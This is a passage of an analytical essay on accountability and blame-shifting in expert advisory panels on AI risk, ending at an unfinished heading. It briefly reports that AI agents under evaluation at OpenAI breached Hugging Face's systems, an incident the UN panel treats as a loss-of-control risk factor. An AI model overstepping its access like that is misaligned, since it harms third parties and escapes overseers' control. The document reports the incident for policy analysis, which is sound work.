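# Accountability and Blame in Expert Advisory Panels on AI Risk

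## What expert panels on AI do and what accountability means

An expert advisory panel is a group of specialists that advises on a decision but has no power to make it. Governments have long used such panels in medicine, food safety and climate policy. Since 2023 they have also set up panels on artificial intelligence (AI), which assess what the newest systems can do, what harm they may cause and how well the known safeguards work. The panels write reports, and ministers, regulators and company executives decide how to respond.

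Splitting the work this way makes sense because voters did not choose the scientists, and few ministers can judge the science for themselves. But when a decision goes wrong, nobody answers for the failure if people accept both the panel's reply that it only gave advice and the minister's reply that he or she followed the experts.

When UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the first report of the UN's new AI panel in July 2026, he said, "We can no longer say we did not know," and added that what happens next "is now up to all of us" (UN News, 2026). This works as a call to action, but it is less useful for assigning responsibility because it doesn't name a person or institution that could be called to a hearing.

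### The panels

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the oldest of the international bodies discussed here. It assesses published climate research for 195 member governments, in cycles of six to seven years. Scientists write the reports. According to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers.

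The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) is also a standing body, though governments do not approve its text. The UN General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025 through resolution A/RES/79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under the resolution, 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments or employers. They produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year on AI outside the military domain, plus shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. In March they elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and announced that its first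 comprehensive report would follow in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a recurring assessment of the most advanced AI systems. The UK commissioned it after the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*, 2024). An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full report, published in February 2026. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies) each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that the independent experts had "full discretion" over the content. According to the report's contributors' page, the nominees gave only technical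 feedback.

It is harder to tell who answers for that text. The UK's science department, DSIT, printed a disclaimer in the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), saying that the report did not represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government. Two sentences later, it gave the Chair, Bengio, "ultimate responsibility" for the report. These statements are compatible if Bengio answers for the soundness of the synthesis without having to hold every view in it. Still, it is odd to be responsible for a text that expresses nobody's view, and the disclaimer does not name anyone to whom he is responsible.

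SAGE, the UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, meets only in emergencies. It met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed, according to *Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025), a report of the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19. SAGE has no standing participants, because its chairs bring in experts to suit each emergency. It does not make policy. During the pandemic its official output was its minutes, which its secretariat wrote as a consensus statement and sent around government after each meeting.

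A third type of panel is attached to a regulator. One example is the EU's scientific panel, which exists under the EU's 2024 AI Act. It supports the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, and can alert the Office to serious risks.

The accountability of these bodies depends mostly on who receives their advice. SAGE served ministers who sometimes had to act within days, and the EU panel serves an office with legal powers, so an outsider can at least work out who ought to have read the advice. The IPCC, the UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report write for many governments at once. The UN has moved away from a single recipient. Its earlier High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which finished its work in 2024, advised the Secretary-General, while the UN AI Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance,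 an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties with no regulatory powers. This gives every country the same evidence at the same time, whatever expertise it has at home, but no particular official has to reply.

### The parts of accountability

People use "accountability" for almost any kind of good conduct in public office. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a professional body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences.

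The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman can expose a failure and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. But Bovens argued that consequences must at least be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

Openness and consultation are therefore not enough for accountability. A panel that publishes its minutes makes a forum's work easier, but someone still has to read the minutes and ask about them. Consultation lets people contribute views before a decision, while accountability mostly comes afterwards.

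By this definition, the UN AI Panel is partly accountable for its advice. The panel is the actor and the General Assembly is the forum. The co-chairs update the Assembly in an interactive dialogue, and a United Nations transcript covers one such session. The resolution provides for these updates "up to twice a year" but sets no minimum. The consequences are slow and apply to the panel as a whole. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference during a review in 2027, but the resolution contains no procedure for removing a member for poor work.

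The resolution encourages UN agencies to take the panel's contributions into consideration. It does not require any government to reply to a report, name an official to deal with it or explain a decision to ignore it. A national parliament can question its ministers about the panel's findings, but it could do that with any published research.

A forum may be unable to identify the responsible actor, even if it tries hard. Bovens called this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a policy, and so many of them move on before it fails, that an outsider sees only "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Something like this happened with behavioural science early in the pandemic, when SAGE had a sub-group on behaviour and the Cabinet Office and 10 Downing Street had their own behavioural teams. Hallett found that the overlap sometimes led to "a lack of accountability with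 regard to advice". Her example was "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would soon tire of restrictions.

Bovens described four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the whole organisation to account, or only its head, who then deals with subordinates internally. It can hold any member answerable for everything the organisation did. Or it can judge each person on their own contribution, which he considered the fairest method. He thought that making every member answer for everything could suit only special cases, such as cabinets and other small collegiate bodies. SAGE, with its 350 contributors, was not such a body, and a 40-member panel that divides its work among groups hardly qualifies as one.

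### Blame, liability and legitimacy

Blame is a judgment that someone is at fault, and people can make it without hearing that person's explanation. Hallett condemned personal attacks, abuse and threats against the scientists who advised during the pandemic. People who send threats are not asking for an explanation, so their targets are blamed without being held to account. Accountability can also occur without blame, as when a minister explains a decision to parliament, answers every question and leaves with parliament's approval.

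Legal liability means that a court can make a person or company pay for a harm, or punish them for it. Bovens treated courts as the least ambiguous kind of forum, because judges apply detailed legal standards. But a panel can give poor advice, and a minister can ignore good advice, without breaking any law. Johnson (2026) reported in *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* that the question of who is legally responsible when AI causes harm "took centre stage" at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. A court could settle that question in a particular case without considering whether a minister had read a panel's warning.

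A body has legitimacy when the people affected accept that it is entitled to its role. The UN AI Panel has members from all five UN regions, which may help countries outside the main centres of AI development accept its findings, but this broad membership does not oblige the panel to explain itself to them. Bovens made a similar point about the European Commission, which had presented wider public participation as a way to improve accountability.

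### Two readings of one principle

The principle that advice and responsibility should not be separated might remedy the gap between advice and decision, but people can mean two quite different things by it.

On the first reading, advisers should share responsibility for the decisions they inform. If a government follows a panel's advice and the policy fails, the panel's members answer for the failure along with the minister. This is partly reasonable, because people who share the consequences of being wrong have a reason to take care, and a scientist with real influence over a policy should not be able to disown it easily. However, the panel does not control the decision. The minister also has to weigh money, law and public opinion, and may adopt only half of the advice, two months late. Sharing responsibility among more people also worsens the problem of many hands, and it gives advisers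 a motive to write overly cautious reports to avoid blame.

Northern Ireland had a similar arrangement during the pandemic. Its chief medical officer, Michael McBride, advised ministers and was also responsible for public health policy in the health department. He told the inquiry that it could seem as though he was trying "to wear two hats". Hallett found it difficult to see how his advice could have been free of the department's position and interests, and she recommended making the post an independent advisory role with no managerial duties in the department. One case from a small administration does not settle the matter, but it illustrates a drawback of the first reading. The government loses an independent opinion on a policy when the adviser is also responsible for that policy.

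On the second reading, every piece of advice should reach a named decision-maker who must respond to it, while the advisers are accountable only for its quality. They would have to show, for example, that they used the evidence properly and were honest about what they did not know. This fits Bovens's definition better, because each actor explains only its own conduct. The weakness is that advice and decisions are hard to separate. A panel that sets out two options and leaves out a third has shaped the decision, even if every sentence in its report is accurate. A minister who has to reply can also meet the requirement with boilerplate. The experience of COVID-19 advisers and climate assessors tests both readings.

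### Why AI is a hard case

With AI, the evidence changes quickly and companies make many of the most important decisions. Evidence also changed quickly during the pandemic, but governments had most of the power to respond. They could close schools, shut borders and buy vaccines. Climate science has changed slowly enough for an assessment every six or seven years to be useful.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* states that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act. This timing problem also makes a forum's job harder. According to a definition by the political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". A forum that meets two years after a decision has to reconstruct what a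 sensible minister could have known at the time, and where the science changes every few months, the minister can nearly always argue that the evidence was unclear.

Experts also disagree about how severe the harm from AI could be. In its first thematic brief (September 2026), the UN AI Panel noted that some experts find human extinction plausible while others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. A forum judging whether the panel's warnings were too weak or too strong would have no agreed standard to use.

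The brief also shows how much is decided outside government. It concerns an incident in the summer of 2026, which *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, summarises. During an evaluation at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, AI agents (programs that pursue tasks largely on their own) breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI decided how to train and test those agents, and the UN resolution gives it no duty to answer the panel.

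Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that the brief shifts blame from the company to the model. They have a point about the wording. In the press release, for example, the panel wrote that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" without saying by whom. But they go too far if they mean that the panel left the company out. In a passage they themselves quote, the panel traced the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", and it discussed civil liability as a way to make those responsible bear some of the costs. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, made a similar complaint about the preliminary report, though he too quotes its statement that "design and deployment decisions" are the primary drivers of harm.

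Some of what critics want is beyond the panel's powers. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* faults the panel for identifying the private concentration of computing power, data and talent without recommending reforms to redistribute control. The panel could hardly have recommended them, because the General Assembly asked for non-prescriptive reports. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* quotes Bengio as saying that commercial and geopolitical interests are "largely dictating the speed and direction" of AI. This is a problem for the second reading in particular, because although a minister can answer for how the government regulates an AI company, only someone inside the company can answer for the decision to train or release a model.

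## How blame moves between advisers and decision-makers

Before a forum can hold anyone to account for a failed policy, it has to work out who contributed to the failure and how. Blame diffusion and blame shifting make this harder. Blame diffusion, which can happen by accident in any large organisation, spreads responsibility over so many people or bodies that the forum can hold none of them to account. In blame shifting, people deliberately present another person or body as responsible for an unpopular or failed decision.

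### Many hands

The problem of many hands goes back to Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist. Like Bovens, Thompson (1980) preferred to judge people individually. His tests in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* were whether an official helped to cause the outcome and whether the official acted freely and knowingly. An adviser might offer the excuse, on the first test, that the minister had already decided, so the advice made no difference, or, on the second, that nobody had the relevant data at the time.

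Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, tested such excuses by describing the failure narrowly. Even if nobody caused all the environmental harm from an oil spill, someone failed to take the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. He also limited the excuse of ignorance. An executive may not have foreseen exactly which procedure a drilling team would skip, but a competent one knows that teams skip procedures and takes precautions. The same approach would work for an advisory panel. No single member leaves a country unprepared for a disaster, but someone wrote that the disaster was unlikely, and someone in the ministry decided that the minister did not need to read that passage.

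Braham and van Hees distinguish "responsibility voids" from fragmented responsibility. In a void, several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, at least some of them are responsible, but for different features of the outcome. Responsibility for most failures of advice is probably fragmented. For instance, a panel may have underestimated a risk, and a minister may then have waited two months to act. Fragmented responsibility is easier for a forum to deal with than a void, because the forum can question each party about its own part.

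Even so, Thompson accepted that the harm can exceed the individuals' faults combined. He therefore wanted an independent investigation to separate individual mistakes from defects in the organisation, and specific people assigned to watch for those defects afterwards. If the organisation failed again, people would know whom to blame. He admitted the irony that adding overseers increases the number of people who share responsibility.

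He criticised the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to assign individual blame. The commission's report cited a "failure of imagination" and stated that "information was not shared". These phrases do little to show whose job should be redesigned. For AI advice, an overseer could be an official who makes sure each panel report reaches a minister.

### How politicians avoid blame

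Thompson's problem would exist even if everyone were honest, but politicians might make it worse by trying to avoid blame. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward topics off the agenda, find scapegoats, leave hard choices to others or support whatever is popular, and this can mean that nobody decides anything. In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, Weaver (2013) later argued that policymaking tends to end in stalemate when politicians mostly attack their opponents.

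Christopher Hood, a British political scientist, grouped ways of avoiding blame into three types in his book *The Blame Game* (2011). Presentational strategies concern what officeholders say, such as offering an excuse or keeping quiet until the story passes. Agency strategies concern who does the job. Officeholders might hand it to another organisation, which then takes the criticism if it goes badly. Policy strategies concern what officeholders decide. They might follow a fixed procedure so that nobody can accuse them of bad judgment.

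An expert panel can help a minister avoid blame through presentational, agency and policy strategies. Claiming to be "following the science" is a presentational strategy, because it makes the decision sound like the scientists' own. Handing a contested question to a panel is an agency strategy, although an incomplete one, since the minister keeps the power to decide. Policy strategies include adopting exactly what the panel's findings seem to support, or putting off a decision until the next report, which could be a year away.

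Advisers can protect themselves in similar ways. They can write so vaguely that no later event could prove them wrong, or agree on a consensus statement (a single text issued by the whole panel) that no member would defend alone. A non-prescriptive mandate gives them a fair reason not to recommend a policy, but they can also use it as an excuse for not stating plainly how bad a problem is.

*The politics of distributing blame and credit* (Schönhage, Bækgaard and Geys, 2024) distinguished anticipatory strategies, which officeholders build into institutions before anything goes wrong, from reactive ones, which they use afterwards. A minister could use both by appointing a panel partly for protection and then denouncing it when the policy fails.

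They also ran a survey experiment with 1,073 local politicians in Norway to test how politicians assign responsibility. Each politician read that results in local primary schools were either good or poor and then chose who was mainly responsible. Most chose school staff in both cases. But when results were poor, the politicians attributed more responsibility to higher levels of government, especially if their own party was not in the national government. Reminding them that school results mattered to voters made no difference. So the politicians shifted some blame, but more towards political rivals than towards experts, at least in a country where local politics relies on consensus.

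Outsiders find it difficult to tell whether a government set up a panel to protect itself from blame or because it needed the expertise. Both motives can be present, as they can when companies hire consultants. Experiments can separate them, because the experimenter can remove any need for expertise.

### Delegating the decision

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether delegating a choice shifts the blame for it, using students in Zurich. Groups of four shared 20 points, worth about $2.40 each. Player A could choose a fair split, which gave everyone five points, or an unfair one, which gave nine points each to A and player B and one point each to two receivers. A could also delegate the choice to B, who then had to make it. B knew nothing that A did not, so delegating added no expertise. Afterwards, one of the receivers could pay a point to take up to seven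 points away from the other players.

In the main version, with 144 students, receivers assigned A an average of 4.27 penalty points for making the unfair choice directly. When A delegated and B made the same choice, A received only 1.31 points and B received 3.96. Players in A's position seem to have expected this, since 56% of them delegated when receivers could punish, compared with only 17% when receivers could not. In a version with ten rounds, receivers continued to punish mainly B, and delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

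Delegating to a person shifted more blame than delegating to chance. In another version, A could leave the choice to a computerised die with a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. When the die picked the unfair split, receivers assigned A 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when A chose it directly.

Unlike player B, an advisory panel cannot make the decision. A follow-up, *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013), tested a situation closer to advice, in which the intermediary could only choose between two unfair outcomes. Receivers still punished the intermediary more, and the original decision-maker less, than when the decision-maker chose directly. They did not single out for punishment an intermediary who could only trigger a random draw. If this carries over to politics, a minister could ask a panel to rank two bad options and escape some of the blame for ruling out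 the good ones.

Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed measuring a person's share of responsibility for a bad outcome as their share of the total increase in its probability. Suppose a regulator has a 30% chance of allowing a company to release a risky AI model. A reassuring panel report raises this to 80%, and the regulator then allows the release, which raises it to 100%. The report accounts for 50 of the 70 percentage points of increase, so the panel is about 71% responsible and the regulator 29%.

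In the experiments, this measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions. It would still be a poor rule for judging advisers, because the panel had no power to approve anything and the regulator could have refused. The measure also assigns the most responsibility to the most persuasive adviser, even if the advice was sound and the outcome was bad luck. It may describe how people tend to blame advisers, which is a reason to worry about the interpretation that advisers share responsibility for decisions.

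Outside the laboratory, delegation protects politicians much less. *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016) reports an online experiment with 1,000 people in England. Participants looked at photographs of badly maintained streets in an imaginary town. They then read one of three descriptions of who managed the maintenance, or no description, and rated how much they blamed the local politicians from 0 to 100.

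People who read that politicians managed the work gave an average rating of 80.6. The average was 4.2 points lower among those who read that a unit within the local government managed it, and 2.7 points lower among those who read that a private contractor did, though the contractor result was not statistically significant. The difference between the contractor and the internal unit was not significant either, so the experiment does not show which of them protects politicians better. People who read nothing about who managed the work gave the lowest average, 75.4, so politicians did no better by pointing to the internal unit than by saying nothing about who was in charge.

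James and colleagues thought that people might blame politicians for choosing a private firm, which Hood called blame reversion. But *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, a later study with 3,600 participants in a Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea, found that contracting out did help politicians avoid blame. In *Where Do Citizens Place Blame for Service Delivery Failure?*, Lee and Kim (2024) surveyed more than 1,500 Americans, who blamed public bodies less when a public-private partnership had delivered a failed service than when the government had delivered it alone.

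Delegating to an international body can increase the blame a government faces when something goes wrong. European governments handed some supervision of banks to the EU after the banking crisis of 2010–12. Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues (2025), in *Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany*, expected this to protect governments when a bank failed. They asked 1,724 people in Germany to choose between imaginary political parties. The parties' features, recent events and the EU's role in supervision varied at random. Governing parties lost between 12 and 18 percent of their support when a bank was bailed out at taxpayers' expense, and the loss was greater when the EU dominated supervision. Sadeh and colleagues had picked Germany as a country where blame shifting was unlikely to work, so it may work better elsewhere. But a government that hopes to shift blame to the UN AI Panel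 may find it harder still, since the panel has no supervisory powers and voters have even less reason to blame it.

Blame fell by about 70% in the Zurich game and by about 5% for the English politicians with an internal unit. One likely reason for the difference is that player A was a stranger with no prior duty to the receivers, while people expect local politicians to keep the streets in repair whoever does the work. Ministers, like local politicians, already have a duty to the public.

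### Accepting blame and citing experts

A politician who has made a decision can still choose whether to accept or deflect blame for it. Miller and Reeves (2021), in *Pass the buck or the buck stops here?*, compared the two. Participants read about a crisis and a mayor's or governor's response, in which the politician accepted blame, blamed others or made a neutral statement. The flood experiment had 1,945 respondents from a nationally representative US panel. About 880 people recruited online read about each of the other three crises. The table shows the percentage who approved of how the politician handled the crisis.

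| Crisis | Neutral statement | Accepts blame | Blames others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 29 | 52 | 23 |
| Bridge collapse | 52 | 72 | 30 |
| Budget shortfall | 42 | 62 | 30 |
| Heat wave | 38 | 56 | 23 |

Accepting blame raised the politician's approval by about 20 percentage points in every case, and blaming others always lowered it. Blaming others also made people significantly less willing to vote for the politician after the budget shortfall and the heat wave, but not after the flood or the bridge collapse. Miller and Reeves found that accepting blame made the politician look like a better leader.

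Accepting blame does not make a minister accountable. Thompson noted in 2014 that leaders who "take responsibility" usually suffer few consequences, and that the search for others who were responsible often stops once they do. A minister could therefore gain approval by accepting blame while also sparing the department and its advisers from scrutiny.

Using a messenger can also be risky. Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame?*, had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announce how the decision-maker had divided some money. When it was possible to shift blame, recipients of an unfair share punished both people more often and more heavily if the spokesperson made the announcement. Spokespersons tended to express regret, while decision-makers tended to give reasons, and *Shifting Blame?* (2018), the published version, suggests that recipients took the regret for an attempt to shift blame.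 This is relevant to scientists who stand beside ministers at press conferences, although explaining evidence is a different job from apologising for someone else's choice.

*Expert authority and support for COVID-19 measures in Germany and the UK* (Heinzel and Liese, 2021) reports the experiment closest to expert advice. In May 2020, Heinzel and Liese surveyed about 2,000 people in each country. Everyone read a recommendation to close schools and workplaces, suspend mass meetings and reduce public transport, then rated their support on a six-point scale. One group read only "It is recommended", with no source named. The others were told the recommendation came from the health ministry, a public health institute, a leading university or the World Health Organization (WHO).

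On average, naming the ministry, the institute or the WHO did not significantly change support for the measures. Naming the university slightly reduced it, mainly because of the British respondents. But people who thought the WHO had little expertise supported the measures less when they saw its name, while the roughly one quarter of respondents who rated its expertise very highly supported them more. The results for ministries and universities were similar.

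Heinzel and Liese did not randomly assign people's opinions of the experts, so the split may have another cause. For example, someone who disliked lockdowns might have rated the WHO's expertise lower for that reason. The study also measured support for a policy while it was in force, not blame after it had failed. Still, citing a panel may not help a minister win over a sceptical public, because the people who most need persuading may be the least impressed by the panel.

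Most of these studies concern money games, street repairs, banks and bridges rather than scientific panels, and in none of them did participants divide blame between a minister and the scientists who advised on a failed policy. Bartling and Fischbacher's large effects show that blame can shift when a decision is handed to someone else, but not how much a panel would take when the minister keeps the power to decide.

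### When an adviser warns

Blame also affects what advisers are willing to write. A simple model shows how. Suppose that a panel must either warn of a harm or stay silent, and that the harm has probability p. If the panel warns and nothing happens, the false alarm costs f. If it stays silent and the harm occurs, the missed warning costs m. The average cost of silence is p × m and the average cost of warning is (1 − p) × f. Warning is the better choice when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × f, which rearranges to:

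p > f / (f + m)

If a missed warning does 19 times as much harm to society as a false alarm, the panel should warn of any risk above a threshold of 1/20, or 5%. But advisers who care only about blame will weigh the blame they would receive for each error instead of the harm to society. If the public blames them equally for both errors, their threshold is 1/2, and they will not report a 20% risk. If the harm from a false alarm, f, is one unit, staying silent about that risk causes an average of 3.8 units of harm, compared with 0.8 for warning.

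Too much blame for missed warnings causes the opposite error. If advisers expect 99 times as much blame for a miss as for a false alarm, their threshold for warning falls to 1%. They will then warn of a 2% risk, even though society loses an average of 0.98 units when they warn and 0.38 when they stay silent. A prosecution like the L'Aquila trial of Italian earthquake experts could push other advisers to warn too readily.

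Scientists' threshold for issuing a warning depends on the ratio of blame for false alarms to blame for missed warnings, not on the total, so halving all criticism of scientists would not change it. To move the threshold towards society's, critics would have to blame scientists for each kind of error in proportion to the harm it does.

Critics who know how things turned out find it hard to judge advisers on the quality of their advice. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, receivers assigned player A an average of 1.31 punishment points for delegating a decision to player B if B then chose the unfair split, but only 0.24 if B chose the fair one, although A had done the same thing in both cases. If critics judge panels the same way, a panel that keeps quiet about a 20% risk will escape blame four times out of five. To judge advisers on the quality of their advice, a forum would have to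 examine their failure to warn even when nothing bad happened.

A panel can avoid setting a threshold by reporting a risk estimate, such as 20%, and leaving the decision-maker to choose the threshold. This fits the view that advisers are responsible for the quality of their advice and ministers for decisions. But it works only if the panel can estimate the risk, which the UN AI Panel could not do for human extinction. Advisers who fear blame for missing a danger may also nudge their estimate upwards.

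### When a panel member objects

A similar calculation explains how a large panel can publish a mistake that several members noticed. Let q be the chance that objecting averts the error, b the member's own share of the blame if the error goes through, and e the cost of objecting, such as extra work and awkwardness with colleagues. Objecting saves the member q × b on average. A member who cares only about blame therefore objects when:

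q × b > e

Suppose an error in a panel's report would bring 100 units of blame, an objection has a 20% chance of preventing the error, and members dislike objecting as much as they dislike one unit of blame. If 40 members share the blame equally, each faces 2.5 units. Objecting reduces a member's expected blame by only 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 units, so everyone stays silent. A chair who alone answers for the report faces all 100 units, so objecting reduces the chair's expected blame by 20 units and is well worth the trouble. With these numbers, members who share blame equally object only on panels of fewer than 20.

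In the model, panel members share a fixed amount of blame. The total was nearly constant in the Zurich experiment, where A and B together received 5.0 penalty points when A made the unfair choice and 5.3 when B made it, though the rules capped the total at seven. Outside the laboratory, the public might blame each of the 40 members as harshly as it would blame a sole author, in which case the size of the panel would not affect how much blame each member received.

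Making small groups answerable for particular chapters is better than having one person write the report. A sole chair has every reason to object to an error but will notice fewer errors than 40 specialists would. If five people answer for a chapter and an error in it would still bring 100 units of blame, each has 20 units at stake, and 0.2 × 20 = 4 is more than the one-unit burden of objecting. Making it easier to object also helps. If that burden fell to 0.4 units, even a member sharing the blame equally with 39 others would object.

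The numbers in both models are invented, and real advisers care about more than blame. Many scientists would report an error because they consider it their professional duty. One could add a term, d, for how much a member dislikes staying silent, and the member would then object when q × b + d is greater than e. In the example with 40 members, any d above 0.5 is enough to make a member object. Concern for reputation could encourage or discourage objections, because a scientist who catches a serious error may earn colleagues' respect but may not be invited to the next panel after objecting at every meeting.

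The model of warnings also treats each warning as separate, but officials may stop listening after several false alarms. And it assumes that a warning prevents the harm, which is true only if someone with the power to act reads it and acts on it.

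## What a panel is asked and what it may not say

A panel's mandate is the written statement of what it must examine, for whom, and what it may not do. It divides responsibility between the panel and the decision-maker before anyone has looked at the evidence. Whoever sets the panel's question should be accountable for what that question leaves out. A panel that can add its own questions shares that responsibility, and one that can recommend a policy has to defend both the recommendation and the evidence behind it.

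### The policy-neutral rule

The IPCC, the UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report all work under a policy-neutral rule, so they can describe evidence and options but cannot recommend a policy. The IPCC (1998) put its version in its governing principles, which it has since amended several times. The UN General Assembly included one in the UN AI Panel's founding resolution. The rule for the first International AI Safety Report comes from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles and procedures.

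| Body | Wording of the rule | Who sets the subject | Who can add to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Reports "should be neutral with respect to policy" | UN weather and environment bodies | Member governments, which approve the work plans |
| UN AI Panel | "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | The General Assembly | The panel, in thematic briefs |
| International AI Safety Report | "neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations" | The Chair, within the field of advanced AI safety | The Chair, advised by experts whom governments nominate |

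The International AI Safety Report has the strictest rule and the UN AI Panel probably has the loosest. A non-prescriptive panel can still report that one policy works better than another, as long as it doesn't tell governments to adopt it. The IPCC is in between, because its principles allow reports to deal "objectively" with factors relevant to applying particular policies. The better-known phrase "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" is not in those principles, but the IPCC (2010) used it in a later statement about its procedures.

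The International AI Safety Report is the easiest of the three to hold to account for its scope, because one named person, the Chair, had the final say over what the first report covered.

In practice, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has come close to making recommendations. Its preliminary report called platforms for dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists "critical", and described one hosted by the UN as a "promising option". In the panel's press release for its first thematic brief, panel member Qinghua Lu said, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones." Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) then reported that the panel had "called" for safeguards to be adapted. Lu did not favour any particular law, so the remark may be within the rule, but most readers of the news story would have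 taken it as a recommendation.

### The case for the rule

The IPCC did not start out neutral. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) quotes the panel's original task from 1988, which was to prepare "a comprehensive review and recommendations", including elements for a possible climate treaty. During the first assessment, one working group debated policy alternatives. Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* describes how several developing countries objected because they did not want climate policy worked out in a body where participants from richer countries outnumbered theirs. Governments set up a separate negotiating committee in 1990, and the IPCC increasingly presented itself as a scientific organisation.

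This history supports the argument that neutrality makes a panel more credible. A government that had little influence over a report can accept its findings more easily if accepting them doesn't commit it to a policy. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, made a related argument in a piece for CFR. He wrote that scientists need freedom from political influence, that governments need assessments that take political realities into account, and that institutions that fail to balance these needs lose authority.

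The rule against recommendations also leaves decisions to elected officials. Whether to accept a small risk of disaster in exchange for cheaper medicine depends on what people value, and a computer scientist's answer deserves no more weight than anyone else's. The rule makes it harder for a minister to pass off a decision as the panel's.

### The case against the rule

Critics reply that a panel makes value judgments whether or not it recommends anything. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied the scientific committees that advised US regulators such as the Environmental Protection Agency. She argued that these advisers could not keep to pure science, because regulators needed answers before the evidence was complete, and deciding how much evidence is enough is partly a policy judgment. Advisers and officials negotiated the boundary between science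 and policy case by case, and she concluded that the resulting advice could still be sound and widely accepted.

The IPCC's "burning embers" diagram shows how hard it is to agree on that boundary, even when reviewers apply the same rule to much the same material. The diagram uses blurred bands of colour to show how the risks of climate change grow as temperatures rise, so that policymakers can judge for themselves what counts as dangerous. According to Mahony, a US government reviewer thought that even implying there was enough evidence for such a judgment came too close to prescribing policy, while other reviewers thought the diagram placed the danger at too high a temperature. For the following assessment, a US reviewer called the chapter almost "theological", while a German reviewer wanted it to engage more with the 2°C target.

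Choosing a baseline can matter as much as choosing a threshold. Suppose 20% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with a new AI model, compared with 10% using a search engine and 18% using an older model that anyone can download. The new model raises the success rate by ten percentage points over the search engine, but by only two over the older model. Both figures are accurate, but a panel that reports only one largely determines whether the new model sounds alarming.

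Salvaggio argued that the UN AI Panel made a political choice when, apparently trying to be neutral, it adopted a definition of AI that leaves out the people who design and train it.

The rule can also help a government that does not want to act. Its ministers can truthfully say that the panel recommended nothing. That would be harder if the panel had to state which options its evidence ruled out.

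*The Honest Broker* (2007), by the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., distinguishes four roles for advisers. A pure scientist publishes findings and leaves others to use them. A science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions, while an issue advocate argues for a particular choice. An honest broker sets out a range of choices so that decision-makers can pick according to their own values. Pielke was especially critical of "stealth" advocates, who push for a policy while claiming only to report the science.

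The policy-neutral rule forbids open advocacy but may make stealth advocacy more tempting. A member who strongly favours a ban on some type of AI system can't say so in the report, but can argue in drafting meetings for a baseline that makes the system look worse. If the member could advocate openly, a forum could at least see the preference and ask about it.

### What governments asked their COVID-19 advisers

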